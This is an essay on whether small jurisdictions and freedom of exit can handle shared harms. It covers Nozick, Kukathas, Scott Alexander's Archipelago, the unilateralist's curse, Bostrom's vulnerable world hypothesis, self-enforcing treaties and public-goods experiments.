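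Nozick proposes allowing pollution when the benefits of the activity exceed its costs, including the harm to victims, and the polluter compensates them. If air passengers gain more from a noisy route than the airport's neighbours lose, the planes may fly, but the airlines and ultimately their passengers should pay for soundproofing and any remaining loss in house values. When each victim loses a lot, ordinary lawsuits will secure this compensation. When a polluter costs every American twenty cents, nobody will bother to sue, although the total would have been over 40 million dollars at the time of the book. Nozick suggests letting law firms sue on behalf of the public and keep any damages the victims don't claim.

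This could work well for the tannery. The downstream towns know where the waste comes from and can count their losses, so a court that both sides obey could make the tannery pay. It would work far less well for a harm with millions of sources and victims not yet born. Nozick limits his discussion to effects on property, excluding unowned things such as a clean and beautiful sky. He admires a scheme by the economist J. H. Dales for selling transferable rights to pollute, but regrets that it "involves central decision as to the desirable total amount". Ogawa and Wildasin's permit proposal requires the same decision.

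Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. Nearly everyone drives, so if we forbid an epileptic to drive, we should compensate him for the disadvantage. But he thought we owe nothing to a man we stop from playing Russian roulette on us, or to a manufacturer we stop from using an unusually dangerous process. Nozick admits that the principle depends on how one describes the activity, since the manufacturer is also earning a living. Communities trying to cut emissions would face the same difficulty. People on a poor island who burn coal are using a dangerous process, but they are also keeping warm, which everybody does, and they might reasonably ask to be paid for stopping.

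### Doing without the state

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) favors many communities but not an authority above them. He describes a free society as "an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions" instead of a hierarchy. The islands are associations that set and enforce their own rules, whether liberal or not. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that people who won't follow an island's rules either leave or are excluded, and that the society counts as liberal because it lets people form islands and move between them.

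Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum*, argued against Nozick that the framework needs no state and that a state would probably ruin it. The libertarian writer Mark Friedman sets out Kukathas's reasons in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* Even a minimal state has to levy taxes, which could destroy a community that produces little surplus. If it guarantees exit, it has to decide how easy leaving should be. It will also have interests of its own and the force to pursue them.

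Friedman replies that Nozick's question was whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Nozick argued that peaceful people who hired private protection agencies would end up under a single dominant one, and Friedman sees no moral ground on which an anarchist could undo their choices. This reply defends the minimal state's legitimacy reasonably well. It does less to address the worry about how states behave, and Friedman grants that Kukathas has "solid grounds" for mistrusting existing states.

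The river is a harder case for Kukathas. Overlapping jurisdictions could help. The valley's towns could form an association for the river alone and leave shop hours to each town, much as Buchanan and Tullock recommended. But nobody can make the tannery's town join. Its neighbours could bargain with it or refuse to trade with it. That may well be enough among a few towns that will deal with one another for decades, but probably not among a hundred jurisdictions that can each free ride.

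In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas compares two arrangements, the Federation of Liberty and the Union of Liberty. In the Federation, communities that don't attack one another leave one another alone, whatever they do to their own members. Some may even forbid their members to leave. In the Union, every community has to respect its members' liberty, so somebody has to decide what liberty requires, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that authority. He finds both unattractive but prefers the Federation, because it has no final court of appeal whose rulings everyone must accept.

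J. C. Lester, a libertarian philosopher, rejects the choice in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's "Two Constructions of Libertarianism"*. He objects, among other things, that Kukathas defines aggression as starting or threatening physical violence. Lester points out that a thief who takes a garden gnome uses no violence, while the police officer who arrests him does. The tannery, like the thief, uses no violence, but the downstream towns would be aggressors under the definition, read literally, if they came and blocked the pipe.

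Lester prefers to define liberty as the absence of "proactive impositions" by other people, which probably covers waste in drinking water. He expects that, without a state, rival protection agencies would apply slightly different versions of this definition. If their standards conflict, he writes, the clashes "will need to be dealt with in some manner", but how to deal with them is most of the problem for towns on the same river.

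### Alexander's Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, by contrast, gives the central authority an army in his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In the essay, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to settle one. Christian conservatives start a colony with wholesome films, free-marketeers start one without business regulations, and some people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

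Alexander hoped to escape the argument over which harms a government may act against. A government that may punish only violence and theft has to ignore tobacco billboards, although they lead more people to smoke and get cancer. But if it may also act against indirect harms, everybody will claim that their opponents' habits are damaging society, and these "arguments never terminate". Nobody has to win them on the islands, but the wizard finds that he needs a united government, UniGov, and most of its powers bring some of the argument back.

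UniGov's first task is to ban war. Nozick had already conceded almost as much, although under UniGov even a colony of pacifists has to contribute to the army.

UniGov also deals with spillovers. If some communities emit carbon that threatens others, it orders them to stop and sends in the army if they refuse. Alexander thus accepts that exit can't solve a global public bad. He doesn't specify how much carbon is too much or who should bear the cost of cutting it. A fishing colony on a low island and a farming colony on a cold mountain will want different limits, and UniGov has to set a total for both. On that question, the colonists again belong to a single political community and face the disagreements they left to escape.

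The third power keeps out unwanted media. If one community wants no films that objectify women, no other may broadcast such films to it. The receiving community decides and doesn't have to prove any damage, which avoids a dispute about whether researchers can measure an effect. However, the power also lets a community's leaders control what its members know. Nozick had warned that some communities would keep people ignorant of the alternatives so that they wouldn't leave.

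Alexander saw the danger, and he gives UniGov its greatest powers to protect exit. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If a community uses the slightest coercion to keep someone, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. Since children may not know that they can leave, UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands. Parents who emigrated to raise their children in one faith might regard this class as the kind of contamination that UniGov had promised to keep out. Alexander overrules them with good reason, because a right to leave is of no use to someone who has never heard of it. But the islanders then have to agree on what a child must be told.

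UniGov even taxes some departures. Parents could move to a colony with high taxes and excellent schools, educate their children there, and leave before paying their share. Alexander would charge them extra tax in their new home. Here the spillover comes from leaving itself, as it did when taxpayers fled the one jurisdiction that cut a shared harm.

Alexander doubts that many people would use the freedom he describes. Americans who dislike their government's policies could move to Canada or another state, but few move for political reasons, because their property, friends and jobs keep them where they are. He concludes that the Archipelago is a useful ideal rather than a practical plan, and puts more hope in subcultures and online groups. People can leave those more easily, but members of an online group still share the same air as their physical neighbors.

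Somin uses the size of a problem to judge whether smaller units can handle it. He thinks emissions need a treaty, but that governments could transfer many of their other functions to smaller units. He is probably right about that. But size is only a rough guide to whether a problem crosses borders. Obesity affects whole nations, yet a town can change its school lunches without harming the next town. The dispute between the tannery and two villages downstream is tiny, but it still crosses a border.

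### Whether disapproval is a spillover

In most of these examples, something physical crosses the border. Suppose instead that people in the next valley learn that the tannery employs ten-year-olds at its vats. None of the waste reaches them, but they are so troubled that they would pay to end the child labor. If their distress counts as a spillover, exit can settle far fewer disagreements than its advocates hope.

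Economists have some reason to count such distress. They usually take people's wants as given, and many count the loss a person feels when loggers cut down a forest she would never have visited. Buchanan and Tullock treated an unwanted tax as an external cost, just like soot. It seems arbitrary to count grief for a forest and ignore grief for a child. But a strict Sabbath-keeper three counties away may be just as distressed by the thought of shops opening on a Sunday. If his distress counts too, even shop hours need a common rule, and people can settle almost nothing by moving.

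In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that wants of this kind conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

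If each man decides only what he himself reads, the prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and the lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. Each of the three outcomes (the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does) therefore loses to one of the others, so no outcome respects both men's freedom and their shared preference. Sending them to separate islands doesn't help, because each still cares what the other reads.

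Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick answers Sen by denying that society should rank these outcomes. Each man decides what he reads, and everyone else chooses among the possibilities that remain. Nozick treats distress in general the same way. No one may consider forbidding an act unless it crosses the boundary of someone's rights, and a racially mixed couple holding hands crosses nobody's boundary, even if knowing about it upsets some people.

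Nozick is less strict about fear. He would forbid assault even if every attacker paid full compensation, partly because everyone else would live in dread of being next. Dread is also a feeling about what other people do. Nozick can treat it differently only because assault already violates a right, so he needs a list of rights before he can tell which feelings matter. He is also unsure about people who can't avoid seeing what offends them. He asks whether the voters of a village may ban nudity or the same hand-holding on public streets, and admits that he has no clear answer.

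John Stuart Mill had defended a similar position in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. He held that a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at it are no more equal than an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it. His hardest case was polygamy among the Mormons of Utah. Mill loathed it, but denied that any community had "a right to force another to be civilised", provided that the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. He made an exception if those who suffered under the practice asked outsiders for help.

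Buchanan's argument for restraint in *Politics and Meddlesome Preferences*, a 1986 essay prompted by campaigns against smoking, appealed more to self-interest. Anyone who uses politics to suppress other people's habits should expect them to do the same to him. In an invented example, three neighbours each have one habit that the other two dislike. Banning a habit benefits each of the other two by 4 and harms the person who has it by 10. Every ban passes by two votes to one. Once all three have passed, each neighbour has gained 8 and lost 10, so they would all have done better to agree in advance not to vote on habits.

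The agreement depends on people valuing their own freedoms more than their control over others. If each habit were worth only 7 to its owner, all three neighbours would gain from the bans. A person with no unpopular habits also has little reason to sign. But most people do something that others deplore, so Buchanan's bargain is a good answer to the Sabbath-keeper.

It's no answer to a ten-year-old at the vats, who didn't agree to the town's rules and can't leave. Nozick himself remarks that friends of liberty never thought that the existence of America made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. Because the child is the one injured, people in the next valley can have grounds to intervene even if their own moral concern never counts. The case for helping her would be just as strong if they felt nothing. Her situation differs from that of the Sunday shopper, who has no complaint for anyone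 to take up.

Lester similarly argues that outsiders may rescue someone whose community is violating her liberty, even if she hasn't been able to ask. He adds that they have no duty to do so and should refrain where they would do more harm than good, so the principle doesn't require anyone to invade every illiberal society. Exit can partly substitute for outside intervention when the victims are able to move. Alexander and Somin both mention the black Americans who left the segregated South. These departures put some pressure on employers who needed black workers, but they did not give the vote to those who stayed.

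Kukathas's best argument against intervention is that an authority strong enough to correct every wrong inside every community is also strong enough to impose its own mistakes on all of them. Empires have often described conquest as rescue. This is a powerful reason to keep the list of common prohibitions short and to require good evidence that somebody is being held or hurt. It is a much weaker reason to have no list, because Kukathas's archipelago depends on people being able to leave, and without common prohibitions a community could stop them.

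Even a short list requires agreement about who can be a victim, and some of the most bitter disputes are about that question. A woman who believes that animals have rights will not be content to live in a vegetarian town while the next town runs a slaughterhouse, just as an abolitionist was not content to live in a state without slaves. Her neighbours may tell her that she is merely offended, but her freedom to move does not prove them right.

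## Game theory of risks that everyone shares

Hardly anyone disputes that an epidemic or an asteroid strike would be bad, whatever they think of slaughterhouses. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on global public goods by the economist Scott Barrett, examines how countries deal with such dangers. It also counts protecting human rights as one of these goods, because people everywhere sympathise with victims. Anomaly (2009), a philosopher who reviewed the book, objected that if our knowledge of a massacre is what injures us, covering it up would work as well as preventing it and might be cheaper. Barrett's approach is more convincing for harms that would strike people who had never heard of them. How separate jurisdictions respond to those harms depends largely on how their efforts combine.

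### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount can instead depend only on the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or only on the largest.

Barrett's book applies these distinctions to countries. Emissions add up, so small countries, such as Anomaly's examples of Monaco and Montenegro, can stay out without doing much damage. In the earlier example of 100 jurisdictions, where a cut costs 9.8 and is worth 0.5 to each, the other 90 would still get benefits of 45 each if ten refused. Eradicating polio is different, because one country where the virus survives can reinfect the rest. Every country therefore has a stake in the stability of all the others, since a failed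 state may be unable to vaccinate its children even if its people want to. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one country with a good enough rocket.

| How efforts combine | Example | Agreement needed | What an unwilling minority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cutting emissions | Countries responsible for most of the emissions | Reduce the benefit and tempt others to free ride |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Every country where the virus could survive | Spoil the whole effort |
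| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country, or several sharing the bill | Very little, if a capable country is willing |

Barrett's full classification, which the research project AI Impacts (2016) reproduced in a blog post, also includes mutual restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons. Countries provide this good by doing nothing, so it costs little money, but a single country can end it.

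Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-effort goods more. Someone who neglects their own section of a dike floods themselves, so they gain nothing by free riding. When one person's effort is enough, everyone can hope that someone else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects contribute one after another and found strong support for these predictions. Hirshleifer thought the same logic explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

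This is encouraging for separate jurisdictions only if they want roughly the same thing, and sorting makes that less likely. Suppose two towns share a dike. In each, half the residents want it 4 metres high and half want 2 metres, so both towns compromise on 3. If the residents then sort themselves by preference, the cautious town builds its section to 4 metres and the other builds to 2. The cautious residents now live among people who agree with them, but they are less safe than before because water can come over the lower section at 2 metres instead of 3.

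### More jurisdictions, more chances of an accident

A well-run laboratory that stores a deadly virus still has some chance of releasing it. If each of *N* jurisdictions has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose, for illustration, that each jurisdiction has an independent 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous virus. The chance of at least one release is then about 10 percent with 10 jurisdictions, 63 percent with 100 and 87 percent with 200. If the virus would spread everywhere, a family that moves from a careless jurisdiction to a careful one still faces the same total risk.

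Independence here means that an accident in one place does not change the chance of an accident elsewhere. This assumption is rarely exactly true, and the total depends heavily on it.

| Yearly chance of disaster | 10 jurisdictions | 100 jurisdictions | 200 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| A shared standard cuts this to 0.1% each | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% each on average, with good and bad years in common | 7% | 19% | 26% |
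| 1% each, but all fail together or not at all | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the third row, jurisdictions are careful and careless at the same times. In nine years out of ten they remember the last accident, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing another. In the tenth year they grow complacent, and the chance rises to 9.1 percent. Each still averages 1 percent, but the accidents bunch together in the bad years, and if one accident is enough to ruin everybody, any others that year hardly matter. The last row could describe jurisdictions that all use the same equipment with the same hidden flaw.

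A shared standard helps only to the extent that jurisdictions follow it. For 100 jurisdictions to bring the total risk down to 1 percent, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.01 percent. If 99 did so and one stayed at 1 percent, the total would be about 2 percent, and that one jurisdiction would account for about half of it.

Defenders of small jurisdictions can fairly reply that new borders don't necessarily create new dangers. If a country with ten laboratories splits in two, there are still ten laboratories, and the risk rises only if the new governments build more of them or supervise them less carefully. Splits are most worrying for technologies that every independent government would want for itself.

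### When anyone can act alone

Disasters can also come from people who mean well and have thought carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

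In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent wants what is best for everybody but estimates an action's value with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value.

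In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but their good judgment in not doing so made no difference once Austin had acted.

Agents can reduce the danger by sharing their evidence, or by requiring a higher estimated value before acting when many others could also take the action. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and four agents only if it looks higher than 1. They could also agree to obey a majority vote. With five agents and a true value of −1, a vote cuts the chance that the harmful action is taken from 58 percent to about 3 percent.

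National law is a less reliable remedy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys their own country's law, the same problem reappears between countries, because the government with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to permit it. A scientist whose government forbids an experiment may be able to move to that country, just as the tannery could move upstream.

The model also bears on Buchanan and Tullock's question of how many people must agree before a group acts. Where harms reach everybody and jurisdictions are fully independent, any one jurisdiction can commit all the rest. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If twenty countries must all ratify a treaty whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one misjudges it and refuses is again 97 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr had to stay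 in the underworld because his release required everything in the world to weep for him and one giantess refused.

A majority vote avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide who votes. If three countries can release the particles and two of them want to, a vote among the three would approve the release even if almost everyone else on Earth objected. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the action would affect, and also excluding any country that plans to go ahead whatever the result, but they don't settle either question.

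The best argument against such deference comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether more conformity would have improved the past. They reply that people may remember successful unilateral actions better than failed ones, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive respect for authority. This reply is plausible but hard to test. Past successes are also poor evidence about actions that could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to record a failure.

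### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than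 half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (Type 1).** Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few people want to.
- **Safe first strike (Type 2a).** A few powerful states can devastate the world and have strong incentives to do so, for instance because whichever attacks first will survive. Bostrom thinks that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence might create such incentives.
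- **Worse global warming (Type 2b).** A great many people each do slight damage because it pays, and the total is ruinous. Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1 percent of their income would be enough to tempt half the world's population.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type 0).** A physics experiment destroys the planet by accident, although everyone had good reason to think it safe.

If a black ball of the last type exists, neither exit nor agreement would help, because even perfectly coordinated people would choose to run the experiment. To show how such a mistake could happen, Bostrom cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that physicists expected. In the easy nukes scenario, he expects people to flee the cities, so moving would protect some of them for a while.

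Moving would not protect people from an easily made virus that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom argues that no state could then acceptably leave its citizens unsupervised, even a well-governed state whose constitution protects their privacy. This conflicts with exit-based pluralism, which is meant to allow communities of people who value privacy above safety. Persuading most of the dangerous people to change their minds would not help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk of the first type by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful of users would be enough for many such weapons.

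Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also warned that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases tends to produce bad policy. Hanson's reply is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the hypothesis as established, but it is less damaging to Bostrom's conditional claim about what the world would need if such a technology appeared.

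### An authority that nobody could leave

Bostrom thinks the world would need both extremely effective policing inside states and an institution that could compel states. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software scanning the feeds for signs of a plot. The system would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

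Many people would consider a despotic world government a catastrophe in its own right. Somin warned that if a world government turned despotic, nobody could flee it, so the remedy for shared risks would itself be a global public bad. Bostrom concedes that such a regime might end political progress for good, because it could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Bostrom replies that the authority would need power only over the worst dangers and over acts that nearly everybody condemns, so it could leave most of life alone. Its builders could keep the surveillance system on standby and require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used it. He argues that waiting for an emergency might be worse, since a frightened government would build something cruder, and a new weapon might leave only days to act. He also notes that decades of obvious danger during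 the Cold War produced only limited disarmament.

These replies show that a world authority could be less dangerous than it sounds, but they don't secure anyone's consent to it. Bostrom says that one dominant superpower imposing its will on everyone else would be enough, as far as his hypothesis is concerned. People who wanted a substitute for agreement because they feared domination would hardly accept that.

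Somin's invented figure of a 1 percent yearly chance that a world government becomes a dictatorship allows a rough comparison. If ten jurisdictions each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent a year. An authority that reduced it to 1 percent would be worth having unless dictatorship were more than about eight times as bad as the disaster. But if each jurisdiction's chance were only 0.05 percent, the combined chance would be about 0.5 percent, and the authority would create more danger than it could remove, even if a dictatorship were no worse than the disaster. Nobody knows the real figures for either danger, and Bostrom declines to say which outweighs the other.

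The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If oppression turns people into would-be destroyers, a more oppressive state will face more of them. A novel is weak evidence for this, but the mechanism is believable, and Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how many such people there are. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the worst ones, and work to deradicalise dangerous people. He also recommends settling space, which would make a kind of exit possible again, though he admits it won't happen soon.

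People have sometimes restrained themselves without a world authority. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and none has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom would say we were lucky that bombs are hard to make. Even so, these cases suggest that if only a few people or governments have a dangerous ability, they may be able to control it by agreement.

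### Treaties that enforce themselves

Sovereign states usually make agreements through treaties, and no world government can force them to sign a treaty or keep to it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what treaties can achieve without such enforcement. Economists usually model the problem in three stages. Each country decides whether to join, the members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving, no outsider would gain by joining, and no country wants to change what it is doing.

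In the 100-jurisdiction example, if a group of *k* members all make the cut, each receives 0.5*k* and pays 9.8. Cutting is therefore worthwhile for the group only if it has at least 20 members. With exactly 20, each member receives 10, pays 9.8 and gains 0.2. If one left, the other 19 would lose 0.3 each by continuing, so they would stop. The member that left would then lose its gain of 0.2, so nobody leaves.

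A 21st jurisdiction has no such reason to join. If it stays out, it receives 10 from the members' cuts and pays nothing. If it joins, it receives 10.5 and pays 9.8, which leaves it with 0.7. It therefore stays out, and so do the other 79.

Each cut produces a net gain of 40.2 for the world, so the treaty achieves 804 out of a possible 4,020, or a fifth. The 20 members share only 4 of the 804, and the 80 outsiders receive the other 800.

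The treaty does much worse than the five large blocs described earlier, each of which would make all its cuts without a treaty. Once jurisdictions are too small to act alone, though, halving them would not reduce total cuts any further, because the treaty would need 40 half-sized members but still cover the same fifth of the world. In *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, a model with several overlapping coalitions produced more cooperation than one with a single coalition. This gives some support to Kukathas's overlapping jurisdictions, provided communities choose to join them.

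Treaties can do much better when everyone knows the exact threshold for disaster. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, analysed a laboratory game run by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players start with €40 each. Unless they pay a total of €120 into a common fund, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have left. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

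Barrett shows that a treaty should make the target easy to reach. If all six players sign, each pays €20 of their €40. If one drops out, the other five do best to pay only €84 between them. The one who left must then cover the missing €36 and keep €4, or accept a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Either way, leaving makes that player worse off, so the threat of disaster keeps players in the treaty. But if nobody knows where the threshold is, each contribution only slightly improves the odds of avoiding disaster, and free riding becomes tempting again. Barrett finds that this uncertainty usually makes coordination collapse, whereas uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference.

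Members can also penalise outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, study treaties whose members put tariffs on countries that don't contribute. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.2 in the 100-jurisdiction example. The cut costs a jurisdiction 9.3 more than it gets back, so once 47 others have joined, joining is cheaper than paying 47 tariffs. Beyond that tipping point everyone has a reason to join, and when all 100 have done so, each gains 40.2 and nobody pays a tariff. With fewer members, staying out may still be cheaper, and if each tariff cost only 0.05, even 99 tariffs would not be enough to make joining cheaper.

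If outsiders retaliate with equal tariffs on members, joining means a trade war with all of them, and the tipping point rises from 47 to 73. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that a promise not to retaliate would be credible. A treaty can reduce the danger of stalling below the tipping point by taking effect only when enough countries have signed, as the agreement to protect the ozone layer did.

Penalties also take away much of the freedom that separate jurisdictions were supposed to provide. If the other 99 have all joined, a community that sincerely rejects the treaty pays 19.8 in tariffs, about twice what the cut would cost it. The members can justify this by pointing to the harm the community does to them. But the community has not consented to the treaty in any sense that would satisfy Buchanan and Tullock, and it can't avoid the tariffs by leaving, because they apply to non-members.

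Barrett and Dannenberg tested such penalties in a laboratory by letting groups vote on whether to link trade to the public good. Groups attempted the link more often when a single vote was enough to create it than when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. But they were more likely to end up cooperating, and earned more overall, under the majority rule.

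## Experiments on leaving, sorting and protecting oneself

The outsiders in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade game could not avoid the tariffs. Other experimenters have let players escape, either by changing groups or by buying their own protection. Leaving works much better in the games where each group's choices affect only its own members.

### Choosing a group that punishes

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published the best-known experiment with free movement in *Science* in 2006. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with the original software and instructions. Twelve people play for 30 rounds. In each round, every player joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into that group's pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among all the group's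 members. In a group of 12, each token in the pot returns about 0.13 tokens to the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing.

Everyone then gets another 20 tokens. Members of one group keep them, while members of the other can spend them on rewarding or punishing one another, and each token spent on punishment takes three away from its target. Each player would earn 52 a round if all 12 joined the same group and gave everything, compared with 40 if nobody gave anything.

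The original experiment had 84 players. At first 63 percent of them chose the group without punishment, where they earned about 44, compared with 39 in the punishing group. By the last round 93 percent had chosen the punishing group, where they gave 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few outside it earned 42. Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the game with 1,008 players in seven European cities. In five cities the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent of players ended up in the punishing group, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its earnings advantage was too uncertain to meet the criteria. In every city, though, members of the punishing group earned less than outsiders in the opening rounds and more later.

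Exit succeeded here without anyone having to win a vote or persuade an opponent. The strict group grew because people could see that its members were doing better. But they did better partly because their pot was a club good, so outsiders got nothing from it.

Suppose instead that the experimenters had divided the pot among all 12 players, whichever group they had joined. If 11 people in the punishing group gave everything and one outsider gave nothing, the outsider would earn about 69 and the others 49 each. Joining them would cut her earnings to 52, and they couldn't punish her as long as she stayed out. Like the 80 jurisdictions that stayed out of the self-enforcing treaty, she would be better off outside.

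### Communities that don't settle down

In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, all players got the same return from the pot. Tiebout's model is about people who want different things, and Robbett (2015), in *Community dynamics in the lab*, created such differences by paying players differently. Nine players could move among six locations for 65 rounds, at a fee of 5 or 15 units depending on the destination. Each received 25 units a round and could give some to the community at their location. Five players got a high return on everything their community collected, and the other four got a return of only 15 percent. There were no spillovers between locations.

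In the nine sessions Robbett ran in which crowding reduced the high return, somebody moved in more than three-quarters of the rounds. Players with a high return would settle an empty location and contribute generously. Other high-return players soon joined them, followed by low-return players, who contributed almost nothing. Contributions fell, the founders left for another empty location, and the cycle repeated. The players achieved only 19 percent of the gains that full cooperation would have brought.

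In nine further sessions crowding did no harm, so an idle neighbour cost the founders nothing and everybody could do best by staying together. People still moved, though about half as often, and efficiency rose only to 21 percent. Robbett suspects that some people don't want to provide for neighbours who give nothing, even when leaving costs them money. Their departures had some effect as a protest. When a community of all nine broke up and later re-formed, total contributions rose from an average of 49 units before to 66.5 afterwards, out of a maximum of 225.

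In 2014, Robbett ran an experiment that imitated Tiebout's towns more closely, with players who preferred different tax rates. Robbett reports that players could sort themselves by preferred rate when a community's tax bound all its members. If residents could also vote on the rate, the sorted communities provided the best possible amount of the public good. Communities that relied on voluntary contributions were far less stable.

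Earlier experimenters had also found that free riders follow contributors when movement is unrestricted, and that contributions rise when groups can turn newcomers away. But in some of those games, members voted to exclude people who would have made the group better off. Moving therefore works quite well in the laboratory when there are no spillovers between communities and each community can make its own members contribute. It replaces agreement between communities, but the residents of each one still need a binding rule and perhaps a vote.

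### A target that everyone must reach

Players could not change groups in the game that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008 and Barrett analysed. Each group of six had to raise €120. Each player had €40 and paid in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that Milinski and colleagues tested risks of disaster of 50 and 10 percent as well as 90 percent, and that most groups failed at the two lower risks.

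At the lowest risk, failing was quite reasonable. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain, whereas one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €36 on average. At a risk of 50 percent, the two choices are worth the same on average. At 90 percent, paying nothing leaves an average of only €4, yet half of the groups still failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose with the risk, but most groups fell just short of the target, so they had contributed most of the money needed and still risked losing what they had left.

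In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players make nonbinding proposals and pledges before they paid, whereas Milinski's players couldn't talk to one another. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

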